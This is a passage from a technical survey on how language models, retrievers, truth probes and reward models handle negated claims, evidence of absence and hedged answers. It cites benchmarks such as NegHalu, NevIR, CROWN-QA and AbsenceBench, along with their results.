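Adding more examples to the prompt helped little. Going from two examples to four, with a balanced mix of original and negated texts, left Llama-3-8B at 51% on negated HaluEval and raised Qwen3-4B from 42% to 47.5%, while Llama-2-7B dropped five points. With no examples, Llama-3-8B scored 2.3% on the original texts and 0.3% on the negated ones, mostly because it didn't answer in the required form. Some of the errors in these tests may therefore be failures to follow instructions rather than misjudgments.

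Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict had mixed effects. With two examples, Qwen3-4B's score on negated HaluEval rose from 42% to 53%, while the other three models' scores changed by at most a tenth of a point. On the negated biographies, every model scored between 48% and 51% with reasoning.

The third remedy was knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to alter particular facts. Seo and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a method designed to leave other stored facts unchanged, to write up to 1,000 facts in negated form into Llama-3-8B. With a set of general facts, verdicts on negated text improved slightly, but verdicts on the original biography sentences got worse. The poor result is unsurprising, because a verifier given the evidence needs to compare two texts, and adding stored facts doesn't train it to do that.

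A simpler approach is to warn the model about negation in the prompt. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, asked models to label about 90,000 common-sense sentences true or false without giving them evidence. About two thirds of the sentences in the collection contain a negation. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 66.9%. Adding an instruction to watch for negation and distracting sentences raised its score to 68.6%, while adding a line listing words such as "not" and "never" lowered it to 66.3%. Telling the model that it was an expert in negation also lowered its score.

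*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that "Is it not probable that ...?" can sound as if the questioner expects a yes, which matters with models that tend to agree with the user. A verifier's prompt should therefore ask an affirmative question ("Does the passage support this claim?") and leave the negation inside the claim.

### "Not" as a clue to the label

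Models may be biased towards judging negated claims false partly because of the datasets used to train them to compare claims with evidence. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the second sentences, and an easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a classifier could often guess the label from the second sentence alone, and that words such as "nobody" and "never" were strong signs of contradiction. In 2019, Schuster and colleagues found a similar pattern in FEVER, a large collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, where phrases like "did not" appeared mostly in refuted claims.

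A model that learns from such data has good reason to treat "not" as evidence. By Bayes' rule:

odds of "contradicted" after seeing "not" = odds before × (share of contradicted claims with "not" / share of supported claims with "not")

In a hypothetical training set where 20% of contradicted claims and only 2% of supported ones contain "not", the word alone multiplies the odds of contradiction by ten. Any imbalance has the same kind of effect, and a model can exploit it without using the evidence. This shortcut then fails on ordinary prose, where most claims that something did not happen are true.

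This would make a verifier reject true and false denials alike, which is close to what NegHalu found. However, nobody has traced NegHalu's errors to particular training data, and it tested general chat models. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that models treat "not" as just another word rather than as a logical operation. The shortcut is most likely in small verifiers trained mainly on entailment or fact-checking datasets. A developer can test for it by hiding the evidence. If the verifier still rejects denials far more often than affirmative claims, the wording is driving its verdicts.

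### Retrieving the right passage

A verifier may also fail on a negated claim because the search step gave it the wrong passage. *NevIR* (2023) tests retrieval with pairs of documents that differ in little besides a negation. Each pair comes with two queries, each matching a different document, and a system gets credit only if it ranks the right document higher for both. Random ranking succeeds 25% of the time. A ranker that ignores the negation does worse, because it prefers the same document for both queries and so always gets one wrong.

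Most systems in the original study performed at or below chance. When van den Elsen and colleagues repeated the experiments with newer systems, the best were language models that read a list of documents and reorder it, but they still performed worse than humans. Training on NevIR didn't reliably help with exclusions, such as a query about flowers "besides tulips" that grow in the Netherlands. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues also report in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* that dense retrievers, which compare numerical summaries of texts, underperform on queries with a negation.

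In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) pooled the documents from NevIR's test set into one collection of 2,081 passages and searched it with a blend of three retrieval methods. The blend ordered only 10.8% of 1,363 document pairs correctly for both queries. When Qwen3-14B graded the top 20 passages on how well they met the query's conditions, the figure rose to 59.0%. A smaller reranking model reached 43.4%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark. When people reviewed 76 of its queries, they considered the two documents equally good for 19 and couldn't decide on another four. They disagreed with the official answer in five of the 52 cases where they had a clear preference that could be compared with it.

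These scores matter less for fact-checking than for ordinary search. Someone searching for a hotel that does not allow dogs needs a ranking that accounts for the "not". But a fact-checker needs the same evidence for "Marand studied in Paris" as for "Marand did not study in Paris", and a retriever that ignores the "not" will fetch it for both. In Bian and colleagues' blended search, the right document had an average rank of 4.0 and its near-identical counterpart 4.2, so a verifier would often see both.

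A ranker that is very sensitive to negation could even do harm by preferring passages that agree with the claim. If one website says that Marand studied in Paris and another corrects it, such a ranker would find support for whichever version the biography contained. A ranker that ignores the "not" is also risky when sources disagree and the checker keeps only a few passages. FActScore keeps five, so it would miss a correction ranked sixth.

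### A signal that does not reach the answer

Even when given the right passage, a model can represent a negation internally and still answer as if it weren't there. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of six open models on 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence without the "not". The models finished the positive sentences correctly 92% to 97% of the time, but the negated ones 45% to 58%. One typical error was to say that an animal that cannot fly is a bird.

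Zhou and colleagues then looked at the scores that the models gave to the two candidate words. For the amphibian sentence, define the gap as:

g = score of "mammal" − score of "frog"

The model answers the negated sentence correctly if g is above zero. It is sensitive to the negation if g is higher with the "not" than without it. If adding "not" raises g from −6 to −1, for example, the model is sensitive to the negation but still wrongly answers "frog". The models were sensitive to negation in 95% to 98% of pairs.

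Zhou and colleagues traced the failure to attention, the part of the network that moves information between words. In the middle layers, attention carries a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". In later layers, other attention components promote words merely associated with the topic, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Blocking attention from a certain layer onward raised accuracy on negated sentences from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B and from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are somewhat inflated because the layer was chosen for each model by its accuracy on the same sentences.

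This mechanism would make a verifier ignore the "not", whereas NegHalu's models mostly treated it as a sign of hallucination. Both can be true because the tasks differ. Word association helps a model finish a sentence, while asking it to find hallucinations can make it more likely to report them. Seo and colleagues also examined their models' internals and found only marginal differences between original and negated texts, but they tracked the probability of the verdict's first word, a cruder measure than the gap between two competing answers.

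### Truth probes

If the answer loses information that the model has, a simple classifier called a truth probe might be able to read the verdict from the model's internal state. Researchers record a model's activations while it processes true and false statements, then train the probe to separate the two groups.

In early work on probes, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes the failure as persisting even when the training data included negated statements. These probes may have learned something that usually accompanies truth in affirmative sentences, such as an association between the words. "Paris" and "France" are still associated in "Paris is not in France", even though that sentence is false.

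*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the result depends on which layer the probe reads. It measures success with AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly backwards. From layer 4 on, probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts. On the negated versions, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning that they consistently scored false denials above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both affirmative and negated statements.

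*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion on other grounds. It hypothesizes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this by training probes on affirmative statements about six topics and applying them to the negated versions, in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, but a probe at 0.55 would be useless as a verifier. Earlier, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that probes generalized better in larger models and when their training data included both statements and their opposites.

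The original failure therefore looks avoidable, at least for simple facts, with a suitable layer, a capable model and negated examples in training. But these probes test whether a statement fits what the model has learned about the world. A factuality checker also has to test claims against a passage that may not have been in the model's training data.

### Larger and newer models

Large models can still give inconsistent answers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment from Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues' *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2024) in which Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

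Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested much newer models. They took questions from six benchmarks, added a negation to each ("What is not the capital of Spain?") and checked whether the model changed its answer. They counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly in the positive form, so the errors can't be explained by the model not knowing the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40%. Among the open models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%. For Google's Gemma 3, it fell with size, from 61% with 4 billion parameters to 53% with 12 billion and 37% with 27 billion. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, call repeating an answer despite the negation "negation blindness".

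The models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to negation weakening the original answer and strengthening a default alternative from the same category, such as Paris among capitals, which is not enough if the original answer is very strong. When the models failed to change their answer, the same components were active, but more weakly. This account gives suppression a larger role than Zhou and colleagues do, perhaps because "not gas" leaves few options to construct, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands. Training Gemma 3 12B to make larger corrections for more confident answers raised the share of answers it changed from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training, and from 47% to 85% on the other five.

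The 52% and 40% are not error rates for checking claims. The models had to come up with a new answer, whereas a verifier only has to compare a claim with a passage. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is also such an odd question that a model might treat the "not" as a typing error. And neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Claude Sonnet 5 is its maker's most capable model. Still, the results show that recent commercial models can mishandle a plain "not", so a developer who uses one as a verifier can't assume that the problem is limited to older models such as Llama-2. Measuring verification errors directly would take a test like NegHalu, with natural denials and an "undecided" option, on the strongest current models.

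Work on Negation Neglect, a training failure described in 2026, gives some indirect evidence on how a large model handles negated evidence. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on documents that told a false story, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres, with prominent warnings that the story was invented. The model then answered as if such stories were true 88.6% of the time, up from 2.5% before training and close to the 92.4% seen after training without the warnings. When the model had the same documents in its prompt instead, the rate was 15.3%. A verifier also reads its evidence in the prompt, so this is fairly reassuring for checking, though less so for anyone who trains a verifier on false claims with a disclaimer attached.

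The position of the negation made a large difference in training. When the denial was in the same sentence as the claim (Sheeran "did not win"), the model mostly learned the denial, with rates of 0% and 7% for the two stories tested this way. Training examples for a verifier are therefore safer if the denial is part of the claim rather than a warning in the sentence before it.

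## Deciding when missing evidence shows that something is absent

Suppose a language model's answer includes the claim "No trial has tested this drug in children", and the checker's search finds no such trial. The claim may be true, or the search may have missed a trial published in a small journal. How strongly the empty result supports the claim depends on how likely the search was to find such a trial if one existed.

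### What an empty search result is worth

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a trial exists, and let r be the search's recall, meaning the chance that it finds a trial that does exist. Assume also that the search never reports a trial that doesn't exist. An empty result can then come about in two ways. Either there is no trial, which has probability 1 − p, or there is one and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − r). By Bayes' rule, the probability that there is no trial is the first of these divided by their sum:

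P(absent | nothing found) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p(1 − r))

If 300 of 1,000 drugs have a trial in children, a search with a recall of 0.6 finds 180 of those trials and misses 120. It also finds nothing for the 700 drugs without a trial, so 700 of its 820 empty results, or 85%, are for drugs that have no trial.

| Chance that a trial exists (p) | Recall of the search (r) | Chance of no trial after an empty result |
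|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.38 |

The last row might describe a common antibiotic, which somebody has very probably tested in children. The empty result is evidence, since it raises the chance that no trial exists from 0.2 to 0.38, but a checker that accepted the claim would still be wrong more often than right.

Written as odds, the formula separates what the search contributes from what was likely beforehand:

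odds of absence after the search = odds before × 1 / (1 − r)

When a search finds nothing, a recall of 0.6 multiplies the odds of absence by 2.5, and a recall of 0.95 multiplies them by 20. A recall of zero leaves them unchanged, however long the search took. The lack of a mention in Wikipedia was stronger evidence against Julia Faye's film credit than against Kang Ji-hwan's donations because recall is higher for film credits.

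The r in the formula is the recall of the whole checker, since the search has to return the trial and the verifier has to recognise it. If the search returns 95% of existing trials and the verifier recognises 80% of those, r is only 0.76. Searching again helps if the second search can find what the first one missed. Two independent searches, each with a recall of 0.6, have a combined recall of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which raises the 0.85 in the first row to 0.94. Rewording the query doesn't help if the index doesn't contain the trial.

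A developer can estimate r by collecting drugs known to have a trial in children and counting how often the checker finds one. Estimating p is harder because it requires knowing the share of false claims among the absence claims a model writes, which can change as the model trains.

### Sources known to be complete

If r is 1, the formula gives 1 for any p short of certainty that a trial exists, so a single complete source settles the question. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) surveys years of research on how to tell which parts of a knowledge base, a large collection of structured facts, are complete. It defines recall separately for each query, as the number of matching facts in the knowledge base divided by the number in an ideal one that contains every true fact of the relevant kinds. A knowledge base is complete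 for a query when this ratio is 1, so it can be complete for winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics and badly incomplete for their citizenships.

Neither extreme way of interpreting a missing fact works well for such a source. The open-world reading treats the fact as unknown, so it never permits the answer "no". The closed-world reading treats it as false, which can lead to absurd answers. For example, *UnCommonSense* (2022) points out that Ascent, a collection of common-sense facts, has no entry stating that elephants have eyes, so this reading would imply that they don't.

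*Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) describes a compromise that needs no extra information. Under the partial completeness assumption, if a source lists at least one value of a property for somebody, it lists all of them, and if it lists none, the rule draws no conclusion. In symbols, where s is the subject, r here stands for the relation and o for any value:

complete(s, r) if there is some o such that r(s, o) is in the source

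The rule works well for birthplaces, but it fails when a source lists only some of several correct values. Razniewski and colleagues use a small example database that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland and omits her Russian and French citizenships. Under the rule, the Polish entry would imply that she was never a French citizen.

A safer method is for editors to record completeness explicitly. *Machine Knowledge* gives the example of Angela Merkel, who has no children. An empty list of children could mean that she has none or that nobody has entered them. Wikidata's "no-value" marker shows that she has none, and *Machine Knowledge* interprets it as a statement that the data is complete for one property of one person. A recorded count can also show that a list is complete. If a page states that 218 people have won the physics prize and the database contains 218 winners, a checker can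 reject any further name.

Without such statements, a developer can estimate completeness from the overlap between samples. Suppose one search finds 40 trials, another finds 30, and 20 of the trials are in both. If the searches are independent, the first has a recall of about 0.67 (20 of the second's 30), which implies about 60 trials in total. But prominent trials tend to turn up in both searches, which makes the estimate of recall too high. Recall is lower still for obscure trials, which are the most likely to refute an absence claim.

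Some questions have no complete list of answers, even in principle. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but there is no fixed answer to whether going for walks or eating chocolate also counts. Whether an entry is complete can also change over time. Razniewski and colleagues do not name a real incomplete entry because readers of their earlier papers kept filling in the examples.

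Broader negative claims need sources with broader coverage. Besides the grounded and universal negatives described earlier, Arnaout and colleagues define a conditional kind, such as "Tom Cruise has not won an award from the Oscar categories". A full list of Oscar winners is enough to check this claim, but checking that he has never won any award would require a full list of the winners of every award.

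### CROWN-QA

Most retrieved evidence has no completeness marker, so the verifier has to infer from ordinary wording how much the evidence covers. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark called CROWN-QA to test this. In every item, the evidence does not justify a "yes", and the model has to choose between "certified negative" and "unknown".

The correct answer follows from a rule with two conditions. The evidence must be complete for whatever it covers, and what it covers must include everything the question asks about. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence:

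"no" is justified if E is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

Missing evidence justifies a "no" only when the source is complete and covers everything the question is about. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". In one example, the question is whether any paper at an invented conference, in any track, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If the phrase isn't in the official index of all titles, the answer is "no". Its absence from the top 20 results of a keyword search doesn't justify a "no", because those results are incomplete. Its absence from the official index of the main track doesn't either, because although that index is complete, the paper could be in another track.

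The two kinds of error are over-closure, which means answering "no" when the evidence leaves the question open, and under-closure, which means answering "unknown" when the evidence is complete and covers the question. A model that always outputs "no" has 100% over-closure and no under-closure, and a model that always outputs "unknown" has the reverse.

The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 matched pairs about academic records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules and conference proceedings. Both items in a pair have the same question and listed facts, and differ only in how the source is described. In one pair, three paper titles come from either "the master index" or "the highlights digest" of a conference. To get the pair right, a model has to answer "no" for the index and "unknown" for the digest, so always giving the same answer doesn't get any pair right.

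Min, Edemacu and colleagues used seven prompts to test two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The plain prompt names the two labels without explaining them. Four others state the rule. Of these four, one also asks for step-by-step reasoning, one for the answer "unknown" when in doubt, and one for a second look at the first answer. The last two prompts ask for a "certificate". The table gives the percentages of over-closure and under-closure, in that order.

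| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, with reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, with a second look | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
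| Certificate, with reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

With the plain prompt, all three models answered "no" too readily, which may be partly because the prompt doesn't define what "certified" requires. Stating the rule reduced over-closure in every model but increased under-closure in Haiku and Gemma. Asking for a second look cut Qwen's over-closure from 26.9% to 8.8%, but it then wrongly answered "unknown" to 42% of the questions that complete evidence had settled. The same request increased over-closure in Haiku and Gemma.

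Min, Edemacu and colleagues conclude that prompts redistribute errors without consistently removing them. This slightly understates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. Adding it to the rule raised the share of pairs with both answers correct from 60% to 68% for Qwen, from 67% to 80% for Haiku and from 51% to 71% for Gemma. But the gains were uneven, as the next comparison shows.

#### Implicitly partial evidence

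The pairs differ in how explicit the evidence is about its coverage. Some state it outright ("this is the complete list"), and others paraphrase it ("the official registry"). In a third group, only the type of source indicates coverage, such as a master index or a highlights digest. A fourth group adds a distraction by mentioning a complete source other than the one shown.

When given the rule with reasoning, the models got 95% to 100% of the pairs that contrast complete with partial evidence right in the first two groups, but only 6% to 15% in the third. Nearly all of the failures in the third group were on the partial sources. With the plain prompt, the rule, the rule with reasoning and the certificate, the models correctly handled 82% to 100% of the implicitly complete sources but at most 28% of the implicitly partial ones. Gemma got none of the partial ones right with three of those four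 prompts. The best result on the partial sources with any prompt was Qwen's 58% after a second look, but Qwen then got only 54% of the complete ones right.

The labels in this group come from how each item was built, not from a panel of readers. Most people would probably agree that a highlights digest leaves things out, but perhaps fewer would say the same about an "activity feed" or a "briefing summary". However, all four types of partial source produced similar error rates, so one debatable phrase can't explain the result. A factuality checker mostly reads this kind of evidence, such as web snippets and encyclopedia articles, which rarely carry a warning that they are incomplete.

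The models did better when a source was complete but its scope was too narrow. With the plain prompt, Haiku got 69% of those pairs right, compared with 26% of the pairs with partial evidence.

#### The certificate

The certificate makes the model write down the scope of the question, what the evidence covers and how completely, and whether that coverage includes the question's whole scope. Only the last item, a true-or-false value, counts as the answer. The other two show where the error is when the answer is wrong, and a grader could store them with each verdict for later inspection.

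A script assigned each wrong certificate to the first field that contained an error. Half of Qwen's 858 errors, 45% of Haiku's 606 and 72% of Gemma's 1,438 began with the description of the evidence. About a quarter began with the description of the question's scope. Haiku described both scopes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion in 31% of its errors, compared with 1.3% for Gemma. A program that compared the two scopes would therefore help Haiku more than Gemma. This analysis covers only what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they reached the answer.

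Compared with stating the rule alone, the certificate improved Qwen and Haiku but made Gemma worse. Adding reasoning to the certificate made Haiku much more easily misled by the distracting mention of a complete source, and its accuracy on the partial evidence in that group fell by 37 points.

#### Real documents

A second part of CROWN-QA uses 533 sets of real documents, about half from computational linguistics proceedings and half from US drug labels. Each set has one question and three versions of the evidence. For proceedings, the question covers two collections of papers. The first version lists every title in both collections, the second lists every title in only one of them, and the third lists some of the titles from both. Only the first version justifies answering "no". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

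| Model and prompt | All titles from both collections | All titles from one collection | Some titles from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, plain | 35.0 | 93.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, certificate | 93.2 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 62.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, certificate | 95.5 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B, plain | 97.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B, certificate | 100.0 | 98.9 | 1.9 |

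The certificate nearly eliminated errors about scope. Haiku and Gemma still treated a partial list as complete, while Qwen handled all three versions well. Qwen's success is hard to predict from the synthetic pairs, where it scored 19% on implicitly partial sources with the same prompt. Its results also depended on the prompt. When given only the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about proceedings, even when the list was complete.

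The drug labels were easier. With the certificate, the models correctly answered "unknown" at least 98% of the time when they saw only one subsection of the warnings, and correctly answered "no" 72% to 98% of the time when they saw the whole section. But the questions are narrow. One asks whether the warnings for atropine contain the exact phrase "Impaired Renal Function". A correct "no" means only that the phrase is missing, and the section could still warn about the same problem in other words. To conclude that a drug has no kidney warning, a checker would also need to rule out every paraphrase.

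None of these three models is among the strongest available. *EviBench* (2026) includes larger ones in its test of product questions, where evidence may be missing or contradictory. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the right answer 86.8% of the time but correctly identified the state of the evidence only 38.5% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.1% and 76.6% on the same two measures. The second measure also covers conflicts between sources, so it doesn't show how well models recognize missing evidence alone. Still, GPT-5.5's result suggests that a model's correct answers don't show that it knows how good its evidence was.

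### Noticing what a text leaves out

Once a verifier has a complete list, it still has to confirm that an item isn't on it. If the claim names the item, this is an ordinary search for a known phrase. Finding an omission is harder when nobody has specified what to look for.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested this second ability with a very simple task. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and GitHub code changes, then gave a model both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. A short program could solve the task by comparing the two versions. They tested 14 models on 4,302 examples and scored them with F1, which penalises both overlooking a missing line and reporting one that is still there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40% on code.

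The models found added lines far more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter, three of the models scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. Their scores on deletions were 57% lower on average. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because a long gap lets a model keep copying until the texts match again.

Fu and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism is the cause, because a deleted line leaves no words for it to attend to. To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. These gains fit the explanation, but the markers also show where each gap is, which would make the task easier for any reader.

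Newer models have largely solved two of the three tasks. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about reproducing benchmarks, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but on code only 23% with a general prompt and 45% with the original one. It found almost all of the missing lines of code, but with the original prompt it listed 13 lines per example when fewer than four were missing. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 results, because the tests were rerun in smaller batches after the model often stopped following the instructions in a first attempt. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of task to study damaged text with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. They conclude that detecting omissions still has much room to improve, although all three models found nearly every line inserted into code.

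A checker rarely has the original text next to the shortened one. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied the more realistic case of a model comparing a doctor's note with the transcript of the consultation. In 293 pairs of notes, one note lacked a fact that the other contained, and in another 202 pairs, one note had an added or altered fact. They tested eight versions of a judge, all using one GPT model without extended reasoning. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of the pairs with additions or alterations (counting ties as half), but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with omissions, where guessing would give 50%. A Gemini judge had the same weakness, with up to 96% on additions and alterations and 55% to 68% on omissions.

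Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped, while rewording the prompt and taking several votes made little difference. With a list, the judge looks for specific facts instead of answering the general question "Is anything missing?" It still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version caught 25% of them and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes, and another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

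The same conversion works for absence claims. "No trial has tested this drug in children" becomes a list of registers and journals to search, with a record of what each one covers. The list may be incomplete, but the verifier can assess its coverage instead of having nothing to assess.

### Three verdicts on an absence claim

A checker that finds nothing can call an absence claim supported, undecided or unsupported. Suppose that an answer has five other claims, three of them supported, and also states that no trial has tested the drug in children. If the checker leaves undecided claims out of the count, the verdict changes the answer's factual precision as follows:

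| Verdict when the search is empty | Score | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 4/6 = 0.67 | A model that denies things, truthfully or not, where the search is weak | Readers who rely on a false denial |
| Undecided | 3/5 = 0.60 | A model that adds denials without checking them, since they cost nothing | A model that did the work to establish a true absence |
| Unsupported | 3/6 = 0.50 | A model that leaves the matter out | A model that truthfully reports an absence, and readers who needed to know |

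How much harm each verdict does depends on p and r. Suppose the model writes the same absence claim about each of the 1,000 drugs from the first example, where p is 0.3 and r is 0.6. The search comes back empty for 820 claims, of which 700 are true and 120 are false. "Supported" would reward all 820, including the false ones, and "unsupported" would penalise all 820, including the true ones. If p is 0.8 instead, 520 searches come back empty, and "supported" would reward 320 false claims and only 200 true ones. "Undecided" avoids both mistakes but doesn't reward the model for distinguishing true claims from false ones.

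FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore have no separate verdict for missing evidence, so under a strict reading of their rules, an absence claim is unsupported when no evidence is found. A verifier that too readily treats missing evidence as proof of absence, as the models in CROWN-QA often did, may accept the claim anyway. Readers could not tell from the published score which had happened. A similar choice arises in clinical label extraction for every finding that a report doesn't mention.

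CROWN-QA's rule offers a way to use all three verdicts. A positive case contradicts the absence claim, an empty search of a source that is complete for the claim's scope supports it, and any other empty search leaves it undecided. The rule favours models that limit their claims to what a source covers. "ClinicalTrials.gov listed no trial of this drug in children on 1 March 2026" can be verified by searching one register, which is complete for its own entries, whereas "No trial has tested this drug in children" would require searching every register and journal in the world. The narrower claim is less informative but much easier to verify, provided that the extractor keeps it. Claimify's rule against sentences about a lack of information could well remove it before verification.

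## How reward models and judges score hedged and negated answers

Many training pipelines never split an answer into claims. A preference reward model takes the prompt and the whole answer and outputs a single number. A judge is a general language model instructed to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Neither shows which sentence lowered the score. If "Marand may have studied in Paris" scores lower than "Marand studied in Paris", only a controlled comparison can show whether the "may" lowered the score.

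### How a preference reward model learns

Developers usually start with a language model that can already follow instructions and replace its last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a number. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where somebody has chosen one answer and rejected the other. If R is the model's score, the loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

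The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

This formula does not take into account whether an answer is true. The model can reduce the loss by using any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. If people mostly choose correct answers, and correct answers contain fewer hedges, then a hedge predicts rejection, just as "not" predicted contradiction in the fact-checking datasets. The model can then learn to score hedged answers lower without considering their content. People may also simply like confident answers. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) add in *reWordBench* that preference datasets are usually small because human judgments are expensive, and that small datasets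 make it easier for a model to pick up incidental patterns of style.

### Rewards for sounding sure

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that reward models favour answers that state high confidence. They took answer pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. They drew the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so the scores were unrelated to the answers' quality. When two copies of an answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even if people had rejected the answer. The researchers also tested two language models on common-sense questions before and after preference training. After training, both models used less of the confidence scale and gave mostly high scores.

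One of their remedies trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence line, m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. With a stated confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and one a point below average loses 0.8. On school mathematics problems, the first remedy reduced the calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.4 points. But both remedies use preference as a stand-in for correctness, so they would still reward confidence in a false answer that people like.

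Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench2, on questions with known answers. They compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and finally a plain wrong one. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across four datasets, and the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer was hedged.

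| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7–10.0 | 26.5–66.8 | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3–23.9 | 46.7–62.8 | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8–10.3 | 24.4–31.7 | 30.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6–62.6 | 35.1–77.7 | 22.6 |
| DeBERTa | 26.7–38.9 | 32.0–46.0 | 9.4 |

The average drop was 22.6 points. DeBERTa, an older model, lost the least, but it was close to chance even without the hedge. The models preferred plain wrong answers in all cases but one. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time.

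Fein and colleagues found that a simple correction removes most of the drop. They averaged the model's internal activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents hedging, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. After the correction, the effect of a hedge on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%.

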